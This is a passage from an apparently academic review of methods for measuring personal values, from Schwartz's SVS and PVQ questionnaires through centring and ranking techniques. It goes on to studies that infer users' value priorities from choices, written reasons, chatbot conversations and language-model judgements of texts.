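Bunched scores can also contain information about priorities. Schwartz's 1994 analysis covered SVS ratings from 97 samples in 44 countries. The opposition between openness to change and conservation appeared in 96 samples, and the opposition between self-enhancement and self-transcendence in 94, so the small differences between ratings must have been at least partly systematic. However, this evidence comes from groups of respondents, where random errors tend to cancel out, so a half-point gap in one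 person's scores is less trustworthy.

### Centring the scores

People also differ in how highly they rate values overall. In Borg and Bardi's SVS sample, all the correlations between the ten values were positive, with an average of .39. Students who rated power highly therefore tended to rate benevolence highly too, even though these values conflict in the theory. The single dimension that best summarised the differences between students accounted for 46 per cent of the variation and was almost identical to each student's average rating (the correlation was .995).

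Schwartz wrote in 1994 that the anchoring steps overcame the problem of scale use. In his later proposal for the European Social Survey, however, he reported that SVS respondents still differed systematically in how highly they rated values, and called it critical to correct for this. One correction is centring, which subtracts a person's average rating from each of that person's ratings. If *x*ᵢⱼ is person *i*'s rating of value *j* and *m*ᵢ is that person's average, the centred score is *x*ᵢⱼ − *m*ᵢ.

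The table shows two imaginary respondents who rate five values. The first has an average of 5 and the second an average of 2.

| Value | First person, raw | Second person, raw | First person, centred | Second person, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Self-direction | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Security | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Achievement | 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Power | 2 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

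The first person's achievement and the second person's benevolence both have a raw score of 4, but achievement is one of the first person's lowest priorities and benevolence is the second person's highest. The centred scores show that the two people have the same priorities.

Centring doesn't change the order of one person's values or the gaps between them, so a developer who only wants to know which of two values a user rated higher can use the raw scores. Centring matters when researchers compare people, sort them into groups or correlate their values with something else. It can't fix bunching, because someone who rates every value 6 will have a centred score of 0 for all of them.

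Schwartz centres scores because he holds that trade-offs between values guide what people do, so researchers should measure how important each value is relative to the others. *Basic Human Values* describes a supporting experiment in which ninety students completed the SVS and then divided money between themselves and another student. Cooperating meant giving up a little money so that the other student would get much more. Among students who scored high on benevolence and low on power, 87 per cent cooperated. In the other three groups, including the one that scored high on both values, only 35 to 43 per cent did. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a high benevolence score predicts little unless we also know how much the person cares about power.

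### Does centring remove something real?

Borg and Bardi object that a person's average rating may be meaningful. Someone who gives every value a low rating may not be guided much by values. In the table above, the first person gives power some importance and the second rejects it, but centring gives both a score of −3.

To test whether people's average ratings contain useful information, Borg and Bardi analysed answers to the 21-item PVQ from 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. People with higher average ratings were somewhat more likely to report a sense of direction in life (a correlation of .22), optimism (.21) and positive feelings about themselves (.24). Centring removed much of the link between individual values and these outcomes. For example, the correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction fell from .23 to .11. Centring made little difference where one value mattered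 most, as with religiousness, whose correlation with tradition fell only from .33 to .30.

These results don't settle the dispute, because people who tend to choose favourable answers would rate both their values and their lives more highly, producing the same correlations even if the average didn't reflect their values. Borg and Bardi accept that the average may reflect answering style as well as people's values, and leave open whether researchers should centre the ratings. Their narrower conclusion, that researchers shouldn't routinely discard the average, is well supported.

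Centring also changes what a score means. In the same survey, the correlation between tradition and self-rated health was −.10 with raw scores and −.22 with centred ones. A person's centred tradition score rises if they rate tradition higher or other values lower. The correlation may therefore be stronger partly because people in poor health rated stimulation and pleasure lower.

Centred scores are ipsative, since each person's deviations from their own average add up to zero. Centring therefore imposes a fixed total, and the lack of one was what made ratings attractive for standard statistics. Schwartz prefers to keep the raw scores and include each person's average as a separate variable, which in effect compares people with the same average. He prefers this to standardising, which also divides by the spread of each person's ratings, because standardising magnifies random errors and hides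 real differences in how sharply people distinguish between their values.

Whether to centre the scores also depends on the analysis. *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), a scoring manual for the revised PVQ, specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not. A researcher who has collected ratings can decide this afterwards and keep both the centred scores and the average, whereas one who has only rankings cannot.

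### Ranking or choosing before rating

Researchers centre ratings after people have answered, but to reduce bunching they have to change the task itself. In the rank-then-rate procedure, respondents put the values in order before rating them. In the least-most procedure, they pick only the most and least important values before rating the whole list. Both make people compare values first but still let them give equal ratings.

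Rankings and ratings can complement each other, because rankings separate values that get the same rating and ratings show how large the differences are. The least-most procedure gives less information about order than a full ranking but requires only two extra choices, so it is more practical for long lists.

The marketing researchers John McCarty and L. J. Shrum compared both procedures with ordinary rating in two experiments. They used the values from the RVS and from Lynn Kahle's List of Values, a survey common in consumer research. With both procedures, respondents distinguished more between values and gave fewer ratings near the top of the scale. The improvement held for lists of 9 and 18 values and for scales of 1 to 10 and 0 to 100. Statistical models of how the values group together also fitted the least-most ratings better than the ordinary ratings.

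A wider spread might only mean that people exaggerate small differences after being made to choose. McCarty and Shrum addressed this in two further experiments, conducted by mail with members of the general public. Ratings from the least-most procedure were more robustly related to other variables than ordinary ratings were, which suggests that at least some of the extra differences were real.

The anchoring steps in the SVS are close to the least-most procedure, yet the Israeli students' scores still bunched, so choosing first seems to reduce the problem without removing it. The SVS lists are also longer than those McCarty and Shrum tested, and two choices may do little to separate the 28 or so values left on each list. The extra step is also awkward online because respondents have to read a whole list before answering, and Schwartz describes the SVS as problematic for online use.

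*Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* tests a different compromise, in which respondents compare two values at a time on a graded scale. The design lets each respondent skip some pairs, which makes the method workable for large sets of values. In a survey experiment about the values of liberal democracy, these comparisons were more reliable and more valid than ratings modelled on the European Social Survey, but took longer to complete.

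## The case for describing a person instead of naming a value

SVS respondents rate terms such as "wisdom" and "social order" on a nine-point scale, which many people find hard. In his proposal for the European Social Survey (ESS), Schwartz reported problems among elderly people, people with little schooling and people from countries where Western schooling is uncommon. They were not used to thinking about themselves in abstract terms, and some struggled to express what mattered to them as a point on a scale. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) add that the SVS also worked less well with adolescents. Schwartz designed the PVQ to measure the same ten values with an easier task.

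His other reason applies to educated people too. When the survey's central coordinating team suggested asking people directly how important each value was to them, Schwartz replied that few people spend time thinking about this. Some have no clear answer, and those who think hard may be puzzled or disturbed by their conclusions and tempted to give an answer that makes them look better. But people compare others with themselves every day. The team accepted his arguments.

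The point about abstract terms has better support than the point about self-presentation. Among Black South Africans and 12-year-old Ugandan girls, PVQ answers fitted Schwartz's circle much better than SVS answers from the same countries, although a few values were still hard to separate. Schwartz himself cites research from Finland and Israel that found no relation between people's tendency to present themselves favourably and how important they said their values were. A portrait's wording can also make people reluctant to say they resemble the person described. In the ESS pilot study, achievement came ninth of the ten values, although it had ranked between third and seventh in all earlier European samples. Schwartz suspected that the wording of one achievement portrait was socially undesirable. His proposed portrait had described someone who "likes to impress other people", and in the final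 version the person "hopes people will recognise his achievements".

### Turning values into portraits

Schwartz's team wrote the portraits in three ways. They made abstract SVS terms more concrete, so that "pleasure" became "It is important to him to do things that give him pleasure". They paraphrased other SVS items, turning "protecting the environment" into "He strongly believes that people should care for nature". They also worked from the definitions of the ten values, using words not in the SVS. They used the definition of achievement to write a portrait of someone who wants to show his abilities and have people admire what he does.

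Each portrait in the earlier versions has two sentences. Usually one states what is important to the person and the other what they like, want or try to do. Schwartz had tried single sentences, but respondents felt that these gave too little detail to describe a real person. He also thought that two sentences would make the meaning more precise and help translators, who would not have to depend on an exact equivalent for one word.

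The PVQ is only partly indirect. Its instructions do not mention values, but respondents still report on themselves, and the subject is fairly obvious. In the version used in the first round of the ESS in 2002, 19 of the 21 portraits contain the word "important", and one begins "Tradition is important to him". Anyone who wants to seem caring can easily see which answer to give.

### From similarity to a score

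Respondents answer the question "How much like you is this person?" by ticking one of six boxes. In the 57-item version, researchers score the answers as follows:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Very much like me | 6 |
| Like me | 5 |
| Moderately like me | 4 |
| A little like me | 3 |
| Not like me | 2 |
| Not like me at all | 1 |

The original ESS form gives the lowest number to "very much like me", so researchers have to reverse the answers if they want high scores to mean high importance. They then average the scores of the portraits for each value. Someone who answers "like me", "very much like me" and "moderately like me" to the three portraits for a value scores (5 + 6 + 4) / 3 = 5. Researchers who compare people can also centre the scores, as with the SVS.

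Like the SVS scale, the PVQ scale is lopsided, with four of its six answers expressing some similarity. But it has no equivalent of the SVS rating of −1, so respondents can only answer "not like me at all" whether they are indifferent to a goal or reject it.

The answers also depend on how extreme the portraits are. When nearly everyone said a portrait was like them, Schwartz's team added the word "very" to make the answers vary more. Four of the 21 portraits Schwartz proposed for the ESS contained it. The coordinating team suggested using "very" in every portrait, so that each person described would be at the end of the scale. Schwartz feared this would weaken the four portraits that needed the word and encourage people to endorse extreme statements in general.

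His choice helps to distinguish one respondent from another, but it makes one person's values harder to compare with each other. Suppose a user cares equally about helping others and making their own decisions. They might say that someone who finds helping "very important" is "moderately like me" and that someone who finds independence "important" is "like me". A developer would wrongly conclude that the user puts independence first, because only the description of helping included the word "very".

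### Why respondents compare the portrait with themselves

Respondents judge how much the person described is like them, rather than how much they are like that person. Schwartz, citing psychological research on similarity, expects the direction of the comparison to affect what respondents think about. When asked how much the person is like them, they look in themselves for the portrait's few characteristics, all of which concern a value. Asked the reverse, they may think of the many things they know about themselves. A nurse reading about someone who wants to be rich might then think of her job, her children and her sense of humour, find none of these in the portrait, and overlook that she wants to be rich too.

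This reasoning assumes that knowledge about oneself comes to mind more easily than knowledge about others. Schwartz thought this was probably true in cultures where people see themselves as independent individuals, which researchers think include most Europeans. He doubted it was true of immigrant groups in Europe or people from rural areas, and suggested an experiment reversing the question in different groups. If he was right, the wording may have no advantage for some of the people the PVQ was meant to help, though their answers would not necessarily be wrong.

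Researchers do not always preserve the distinction when describing the method. According to *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, for example, respondents indicate how similar they are to the other person. Anyone adapting the PVQ for an AI system should therefore copy the question from the questionnaire itself.

### The versions

| Version | Values | Portraits for each value | Length of each portrait |
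|---|---|---|---|
| 40 items | 10 | 3 to 6 | Two sentences |
| 21 items | 10 | 2, or 3 for universalism | Two sentences |
| 57 items | 19 | 3 | One sentence |
| 20 items | 19, or the original 10 | 1, or 2 for achievement | Usually one sentence |

Schwartz wrote the 21-item version for the ESS, which had room for only 21 questions on values. Nine of the ten values have just two portraits each, so each of these has only 11 possible scores, in half-point steps, and ties are likely.

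The ESS adopted the newest version, which has 20 items, from its twelfth round in 2025–26, as the survey moved from interviews to online and paper questionnaires. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe the change in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*. Eighteen of this version's 19 scores rest on a single answer with six options, so every respondent will have ties. Ties matter less for a survey that compares large groups than for a developer who wants to know one user's priorities.

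In the older versions, respondents read about someone of their own gender, so there are separate "he" and "she" forms in languages that need them. The 20-item version describes "this person" and uses "they" for everyone, because printing both forms would have made the paper questionnaire longer and the gendered forms excluded non-binary people. Many languages have no neutral equivalent of "they", so translators may use the grammatical gender of the word for "person". In French, for example, the pronoun for "la personne" is "elle" ("she"), even when the respondent is a man.

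Before the new version went into a large German household survey, researchers tested it in interviews with 21 people, including refugees. Several Ukrainian refugees said that the war and their displacement had changed them, and asked whether they should answer as they were before or as they were now. The researchers added the word "now" to the instructions. The same uncertainty could arise whenever a developer asks someone about their values after a major change in their life.

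### Two statements in one portrait

The coordinating team's main objection was that a two-sentence portrait might combine two questions, which survey researchers call a double-barrelled question. One proposed portrait described a person who wants an exciting life and likes to take risks. Two people could value excitement equally but differ in how much they like risk, and the more cautious one would not know which sentence to answer.

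Schwartz replied that both sentences expressed a motivation for the same goal. His team had tested the portraits and revised them until respondents rarely noticed any inconsistency. The coordinating team was not convinced and ran an experiment in the pilot study. They split each of three portraits into a statement about importance and one about feelings, then asked respondents about each part and the complete portrait.

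Among about 200 Dutch respondents, the two sentences in each of the three portraits correlated at .85, .91 and .95 after correction for measurement error. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two sentences measured exactly the same thing, but the team considered them close enough for practical purposes, and the British results were similar. That judgement is generous for the lowest figure, since two measures that correlate at .85 share only about 72 per cent of their variation. The second sentence did little harm in these portraits, but the team found no sign that combining the two made the answers more reliable or valid.

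Schwartz and colleagues later replaced the two-sentence portraits with single sentences in the 57-item version to avoid double-barrelled items. Schwartz then recommended the same change to the ESS because it would remove "what little double-barreledness there is" (quoted in Hanson, Sommer and colleagues, 2025, *Questionnaire design of the revised Human Values Scale for cross-cultural surveys*).

The new wording also addresses a smaller objection from the coordinating team, that some portraits described general beliefs instead of personal goals. The old conformity portrait described someone who believes that people should do what they are told. A respondent could agree with that as a rule for others without caring much about following rules themselves. The portrait in the 20-item version describes someone who thinks it is important "never to violate rules or regulations".

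### Different things under one value

Another objection was that the portraits for a single value did not always belong together. The coordinating team pointed to universalism, which combined equality and listening to different people with care for nature, and to tradition, which combined religious belief with being satisfied with what one has. Schwartz defended the variety, arguing that without the portrait about nature, for instance, the survey would be less useful for explaining attitudes to the environment.

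He revised one of the two tradition portraits after the pilot study because religious belief was the lowest-rated item of all. The new portrait was about following the customs of one's religion or family, but the answers to the two tradition portraits were no more consistent than before.

In *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, Knoppen and Saris (2009) tested the 40-item version of the portrait questionnaire on two samples of 395 and 321 German students. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify which items measure which value and then test whether the correlations between answers fit. In the larger sample, the ten-value model fitted poorly, and a diagnostic program flagged 78 possible errors in it.

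Of the three portraits for power, one describes a person who wants to be rich, and the other two describe people who want to lead and make decisions. In the two samples, the portrait about being rich correlated at only .25 on average with the other power portraits, but at .37 and .44 with the portraits for achievement. Knoppen and Saris concluded that it belonged with achievement. The tradition portraits also fell into two groups, tradition and humility, which correlated at only about .3.

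Two people can have the same average score for a value but want different things. Suppose one user scores 6 for wanting to be rich and 3 for each of the other two power portraits, while another scores 2 for wanting to be rich and 5 for each of the other two. Both get a power score of 4. If they asked an assistant whether to accept a better-paid job with less authority, the first user would probably want the job and the second would not, but an assistant using only the power score would have no reason to advise them differently.

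Students may not be typical, so Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues (2012), including Schwartz, repeated the analysis with a representative sample of 1,966 Germans in *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz’ Portrait Value Questionnaire items*. Wanting to be rich was again linked to achievement, and the portraits for self-direction again split into independence of thought and independence of action. But the four tradition portraits fitted a single value reasonably well when the researchers analysed them alone, so the split between tradition and humility may be less clear in the general population than among students.

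### Neighbouring values that overlap

Mixed portraits also make it harder to tell neighbouring values apart. In analyses of the 21-item ESS version, three pairs were too highly correlated to measure separately: universalism and benevolence, conformity and tradition, and power and achievement. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that researchers had to merge each pair, which left seven values instead of ten.

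A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Let *r*_A be the average correlation among the portraits for value A, *r*_B the same for value B, and *r*_AB the average correlation between a portrait for A and a portrait for B. If all the portraits for a value measure it equally well, the estimated correlation between the two values is *r*_AB / √(*r*_A × *r*_B). If all three averages are .3, the estimate is 1, so the two values are statistically indistinguishable. If *r*_AB rises to .35, the estimate is 1.17. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so the researchers must have grouped the portraits wrongly. Portraits that have little in common lower *r*_A and *r*_B, and a portrait that belongs with the neighbouring value raises *r*_AB.

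Schwartz argued in defence that values shade into one another like colours, so some overlap is unavoidable. He preferred to judge the portraits by mapping all their correlations at once. On a map of answers from 11,128 people in six countries, each of the 21 portraits fell in the region of the value it was meant to measure, and the ten regions followed the order of the circle almost exactly.

The map is good evidence for the order of the values, but weaker evidence that each should be scored separately. Schwartz drew the borders between regions knowing which portraits should fall on each side, and two values can occupy separate regions even if most people score about the same on both. This overlap would cause few problems in dilemmas between opposite values, like those in Park and colleagues' study. It would matter if a developer wanted to know whether a user puts close friends or humanity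 as a whole first, because benevolence and universalism are one of the pairs researchers had to merge.

In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues accepted much of the criticism. They traced the inconsistent answers and the overlap to the variety of the items. In the 57-item version, they defined the values more narrowly and wrote three similar portraits for each. Wealth and control over people, for example, became separate values. When they tried an early form of the questionnaire on 6,059 people in ten countries, they could distinguish all 19 values.

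With the revised form, Schwartz and Cieciuch distinguished almost all the values in each of 49 cultural groups. But they tested each of the four broader categories of values in a separate model, so these tests did not show whether neighbouring values from different categories, such as independence of thought and tolerance, were distinct. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, measured the 19 values consistently among 9,590 people in China.

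A shorter questionnaire can also avoid the overlap if it covers less. Beierlein and colleagues measured 11 values with 33 items from an experimental version of the PVQ. They kept only one component of each value and did not have to merge any values. Researchers who already have answers to the 40-item version can recover some of the detail without a new survey. *Applying the Refined Values Theory to Past Data* (2013) identified several of the narrower values in answers from 7,352 people in 13 countries.

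## The case for inferring values from concrete judgements and conversation

People who complete the RVS, SVS or PVQ describe their values without a particular decision in mind. Some AI researchers think this misses what a developer most needs to know, and would rather start from a concrete decision and work back to the values behind it. For example, a questionnaire might show that a homeowner cares about both nature and money, but not which of them led her to install solar panels.

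Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, cite criticism that value questionnaires are incomplete and insensitive to context, but accept that choices are ambiguous too. Someone may install solar panels for sustainability, economic efficiency, both or neither, so they use people's written reasons as well as their choices. They draw on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that someone who values a thing treats it as a reason when deciding what to do, so a value that influenced a considered choice should appear in the person's explanation.

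This assumption works best for decisions that people have thought through. When explaining a decision, they can still leave out a value that they take for granted or would rather not admit to.

### Estimating priorities from choices and reasons

The researchers used an online consultation about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. In April and May 2020, 1,376 people divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one of their allocations, giving 3,229 reasons in all. Four annotators read the reasons and agreed on a list of 18 values that people had mentioned. Liscio and colleagues used the five most common.

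They first drew up a grid showing which values were relevant to which policies. A value counted as relevant to a policy if at least 20 of the reasons for that policy mentioned it. Everyone started with the same grid, and the researchers compared five ways of working out a person's order of values:

- **Choices only.** Each value scores the total points that the person gave to the policies it is relevant to.
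- **Reasons only.** Each value scores one point every time the person mentions it.
- **Reasons as tie-breakers.** If two values tie on choices and the person mentioned only one of them, that one goes first.
- **Reasons before choices.** Suppose a person explains a policy by one value, but an unmentioned value scores higher on choices. The researchers assume that the unmentioned value did not matter to this person for this policy, remove it from that part of the person's grid and recalculate the scores.
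- **Reasons compared across policies.** Suppose a person supports one policy for the sake of leadership and another for the sake of self-determination, although the grid links both values to both policies. The researchers keep only the value that the person mentioned for each policy.

The table applies the "reasons before choices" method to an imaginary participant. She gives 30 points to having the municipality take the lead, 40 to letting residents act for themselves, 10 to leaving it to the market and 20 to generating energy at a few large sites. She explains only the 40 points, and the only reason she gives is self-determination.

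| Value | Municipality (30) | Residents (40) | Market (10) | Large sites (20) | Score from choices | Score after her reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant | 100 | 60 |
| Nature and landscape | Relevant | Relevant | – | Relevant | 90 | 50 |
| Leadership | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant | – | 80 | 40 |
| Cooperation | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant | – | 80 | 40 |
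| Self-determination | Relevant | Relevant | – | – | 70 | 70 |

Self-determination ranks last if only her choices are counted. When her reason is also considered, the other four values each lose the 40 points from the residents' policy, and self-determination ranks first. A single sentence can therefore reverse the result, so misreading it could produce the wrong ranking.

Choices alone were a poor guide to people's values in this consultation. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so it scored 100 and came first, or tied for first, no matter how people divided their points. When the researchers counted only people's reasons, leadership came first on average.

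To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values each participant put first. The most successful method combined the three methods that use both choices and reasons. Where the evaluators agreed, this combination matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Counting only the reasons worked almost as well.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The two evaluators agreed on only 122 (45 per cent) of the 269 comparisons they both judged. They had also read the participants' reasons, and this favoured any method that used those reasons. Nobody asked the participants whether the results were right. The experiment shows that a program can partly imitate an outsider's reading of someone's reasons, but not that this reading matches the person's own priorities.

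### When choices and reasons conflict

In a working system, a language model would label the values in each reason a person gives. If the person's choices and reasons conflicted, the model might just have mislabelled a reason, and the person could correct the label. If the label was right, the person might have different assumptions about what the policy would achieve, or might not be acting on their values. Liscio and colleagues would invite such people to reflect, and then to change their choice or add to their reasons.

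These conversations take effort, so the researchers proposed starting with the people whose choices and reasons conflicted most. They measured conflict with the Kemeny distance, which compares two rankings of the same values. It adds 2 for each pair of values ranked in opposite order and 1 for each pair tied in only one ranking. For five values, the distance ranges from 0 to 20.

They tested the idea in a simulation, using the annotators' labels in place of participants' corrections. Choosing people by the size of the conflict worked no better than choosing them at random. The conflict measure tended to select people who had written little, because values they never mentioned all tied at zero and this was counted as evidence of conflict. The imaginary participant in the table would have a distance of 13, although the only reason she wrote fits her largest allocation of points.

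### Values from casual conversation

Conversation might fill some of these gaps, because people mention many parts of their lives without being asked about their values. For *AI and My Values*, 20 people chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that acted as a curious friend. Day's instructions did not mention values. On average, participants sent 159 messages and spent 3.3 hours chatting. They were in their twenties and came from the researchers' networks, so they may not be typical users.

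Participants also completed the 57-item PVQ. A language model then used their chats to predict each participant's answer to every item and explain the prediction. The predictions matched the participants' answers 30 per cent of the time and were within one point 64 per cent of the time. If both had been picked at random from the six possible answers, these figures would have been 17 and 44 per cent. Across the values, the predicted and actual scores correlated at about .58.

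Being within one point can be a misleading standard. For independence of thought, the model came within one point three-quarters of the time, but its agreement with participants was .01 on an index where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Most participants probably gave this value similar scores, so the model could come close without distinguishing between them. The highest agreement on this index was .48, for humility.

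Some of the errors occurred because a participant hadn't mentioned a subject. The model predicted that one such man would rate national security 2 out of 6, but he rated it 5. Other errors came from giving too much weight to a detail. The model predicted that another participant cared little about being wealthy, partly because he had eaten a cheap kebab for lunch. It also predicted a score of 6 on wanting never to be shamed for a woman who called herself "embarrassed to exist". She had answered 3, and explained that she didn't really care what other people thought of her.

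Participants then compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the chart based on their own PVQ answers and five preferred the model's. Some of the five thought their own answers were at fault. One had misread several questions, and another said she tended to choose answers in the middle, which she attributed to being Korean. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 believed that AI can understand human values, but 17 worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles.

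The researchers also had a model answer five questions on each participant's behalf, once using the chats and once using only the 19 PVQ scores. Two questions were about wealth and community, and participants had written the other three. On a scale from 0 per cent ("not like me at all") to 100 per cent ("very much like me"), participants rated the answers based on chats 77 per cent on average and those based on the PVQ 73 per cent. The answers based on chats also copied participants' style and used details from their lives, which probably raised their ratings. On this evidence, a month of conversation revealed little more about people's general priorities than a questionnaire did. Supporters of the contextual approach could reply that general priorities are the wrong target, and that comparing the chats with PVQ answers assumes the standard they dispute.

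### Asking about options singly or together

Researchers who ask about concrete situations still have to choose a format for the answers. In 2023, five bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology tested answer formats for an assistant that would help people live more healthily. They used situations that make a goal harder to meet, such as going to a party while trying to drink more water.

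Some participants judged each option separately, for example by rating how much they agreed that drinking water is socially acceptable, then how much they agreed that drinking sugary drinks is. Others rated how much they agreed that water is more acceptable than sugary drinks. The students built graphical and text interfaces for both kinds of question, but spoken interfaces only for questions about a single option. Participants then corrected the profile the program had built from their answers, and the students treated fewer or smaller corrections as a sign of accuracy.

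Mendez (2023), in *Eliciting Personal Values through Isolation Questioning*, tested single questions in a graphical interface with 15 people, who made an average of 1.3 corrections to their profiles. Krupskis (2023), in *Designing Graphical User Interface To Elicit Personal Values*, tested comparisons in a graphical interface with another 15 people, who made an average of 5.3. The difference may have more to do with the scoring than with the questions. If someone strongly agreed that water was more acceptable than sugary drinks, the program gave water 10 and sugary drinks −10. Because this scoring imposed a fixed total, as a ranking does, a person who found both acceptable had to correct the profile.

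But comparisons did not always lead to more corrections. Krupskis reports an average of only 0.8 for the text interface with comparisons. Yet when five members of the research group tried several of the interfaces, that one needed the largest corrections, while the spoken interface with single questions needed the smallest. The samples are small and the results conflict, so the experiments are exploratory and can't show which format is best.

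Mendez also found that when the question mentioned an obstacle such as a party, participants' combined ratings of the healthier option fell for every value. Mendez concludes that people prioritise different values in different situations, but participants rated how well an action served a value, not how important the value was. Someone may find water less acceptable at a party while caring about social acceptance as much as ever. This fits Schwartz's theory, in which a stable value can favour different actions in different settings. The finding is therefore weak evidence that people's priorities change with the situation, though it is still a good reason to ask about the situation.

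### Rating and ranking an AI's responses

Developers also learn what people want by asking them to judge an AI's responses. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the format of these judgements matters. In one format, people rated each response separately from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw two responses and chose the better one or called them equal.

The researchers converted each pair of ratings into a preference, so a 5 for response A and a 4 for response B counted as a preference for A. They called the two formats consistent when the ratings and the direct choice gave the same result, including a tie. People's judgements were consistent for only 41 per cent of pairs, and those of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that judged a larger set of responses, were consistent for 42 per cent.

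| Result for each pair of responses | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same response | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Only one format gave a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats favoured opposite responses | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format. People's ratings and choices favoured opposite responses in only about one pair in seven.

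Much of the remaining disagreement may have come from differences between people, because one group of 13 rated the responses and another group of 13 chose between them. In a further test, people rated both responses side by side. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings for 58 per cent of pairs, almost as often as the choices had, even though both tasks used ratings. So the study does not show that an individual's preferences usually change between rating and ranking. Random variation and the effect of seeing two responses together could explain much of the inconsistency.

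The format also affected which AI system looked better. The researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements to train two scoring models, one on ratings and one on choices. Each scoring model then picked the best of 64 responses from the same language model, and the researchers counted how often people preferred its picks to another model's responses. When people judged by choosing between responses, the scoring model trained on choices raised this win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were similar, at 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings.

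### Judging how strongly a text expresses a value

Anyone who infers values from conversation also has to judge how strongly a message expresses them. An ordinary ranking doesn't measure this, but Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, derived a measure of strength from rankings. They scored texts from −10 (strong opposition to a value) to 10 (strong support). In the rating method, a language model gave each text a number. In the ranking method, a model ranked each text with five others whose scores the researchers had already estimated. If a text usually came between texts scored 3 and 6, for example, its score was probably between 3 and 6.

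The researchers repeated the ranking three times with different comparison texts, then calculated the score that best fit the results. They used the Plackett–Luce model, in which each text *i* has an underlying strength *θ*ᵢ. The probability that it comes first among the texts still to be placed is exp(*θ*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*θ*) over those texts. If two texts' strengths differ by 1, the stronger should come first about 73 per cent of the time.

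They compared the two methods on 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values:

| Measure | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance between models' scores for a text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Texts that some models scored as support and others as opposition | 48% | 29% |
| Average change in score after rewording the instructions | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
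| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts scores higher | 77.4% | 84.2% |

The ranking scores were much more stable and somewhat closer to human judgement. Some of the stability probably comes from combining several comparisons, whereas the rating method used a single number. Kim and colleagues also collected ratings from 25 people. The ranking scores differed from these by 1.4 points on average, while the ratings from four language models differed by 2.1 to 4.2.

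The results of this study suggest that a developer who uses a language model to find values in conversations should have it compare messages with known examples instead of asking it for a score. They don't show that people should rank their own values, because the rankings came from language models judging texts.

### One opinion, several values

Schwartz's main objection to inferring values from opinions is that one opinion can rest on several values. Someone may oppose a wind farm to protect the landscape, to save public money or to keep outsiders from deciding for the village. Opinions also depend on circumstances. Inflation and unemployment, for example, affected who counted as a materialist on Inglehart's index. Likewise, if a user has just lost her job and writes about little except money, a chatbot might conclude that she puts security above everything else, when she is only dealing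 with an urgent problem. One participant in *AI and My Values* said that if she kept talking about her job, the AI's impression of her would come only from that part of her life.

Inglehart's respondents only chose between items, so researchers could not tell a lasting priority from a worry about that year's prices. Supporters of the contextual approach can answer that they ask for reasons to make this distinction. If Inglehart's researchers had asked why, some people would have mentioned their rent and others the kind of society they wanted.

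But someone then has to decide which values a reason expresses, and people often disagree about this. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,079 Americans to judge how strongly posts on the social network X expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. They collected 32,370 sets of ratings for 5,211 posts. Everyone who read the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" thought it strongly expressed concern for equality, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. On average, two people's ratings of the same post correlated at only .20, even though all participants had completed training and passed a test.

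Epstein and colleagues call this correlation a very conservative measure of agreement. Many posts express few values, so most of the 19 ratings are zero. If two people each see a single, different value in a post, their ratings correlate at about −.05, although they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If neither sees any values, the correlation is undefined, so the researchers had to leave out these cases of perfect agreement. Agreement is therefore higher than .20 suggests, but the disagreement about values such as humility and caring was still substantial.

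The readers' own values also seemed to affect which values they saw in a post. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly readers held the value helped predict whether they would see it. If the same happens when annotators label users' messages, an AI system trained on those labels could attribute the annotators' values to its users.

One reply is that an AI can learn how each person interprets values. Epstein and colleagues asked every participant 25 extra questions about posts that had divided people in an earlier study, and used the answers to adjust a language model's predictions. The adjusted predictions correlated at .33 with a person's own ratings, compared with .29 for a model trained only on posts that people had mostly agreed about. The improvement was small and required another questionnaire. The adjusted model also has a narrower purpose,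 since it predicts which values a person will see in someone else's post, not which values that person holds.

Supporters can also point out that people interpret questionnaire items differently. One participant in *AI and My Values* struggled with the PVQ portrait about wanting a "secure and stable" country because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican. In a conversation, she could have explained what she meant, but a developer who saw only her questionnaire score would not know she had hesitated.

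The contextual approach is most convincing when users can correct the AI's interpretation, as Liscio and colleagues propose. Even then, a user may defer to a fluent explanation. The man whose concern for national security the model had missed began to doubt his own answer after reading its reasoning. He said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." A developer could reduce this risk by asking users for their own view before showing them the AI's.

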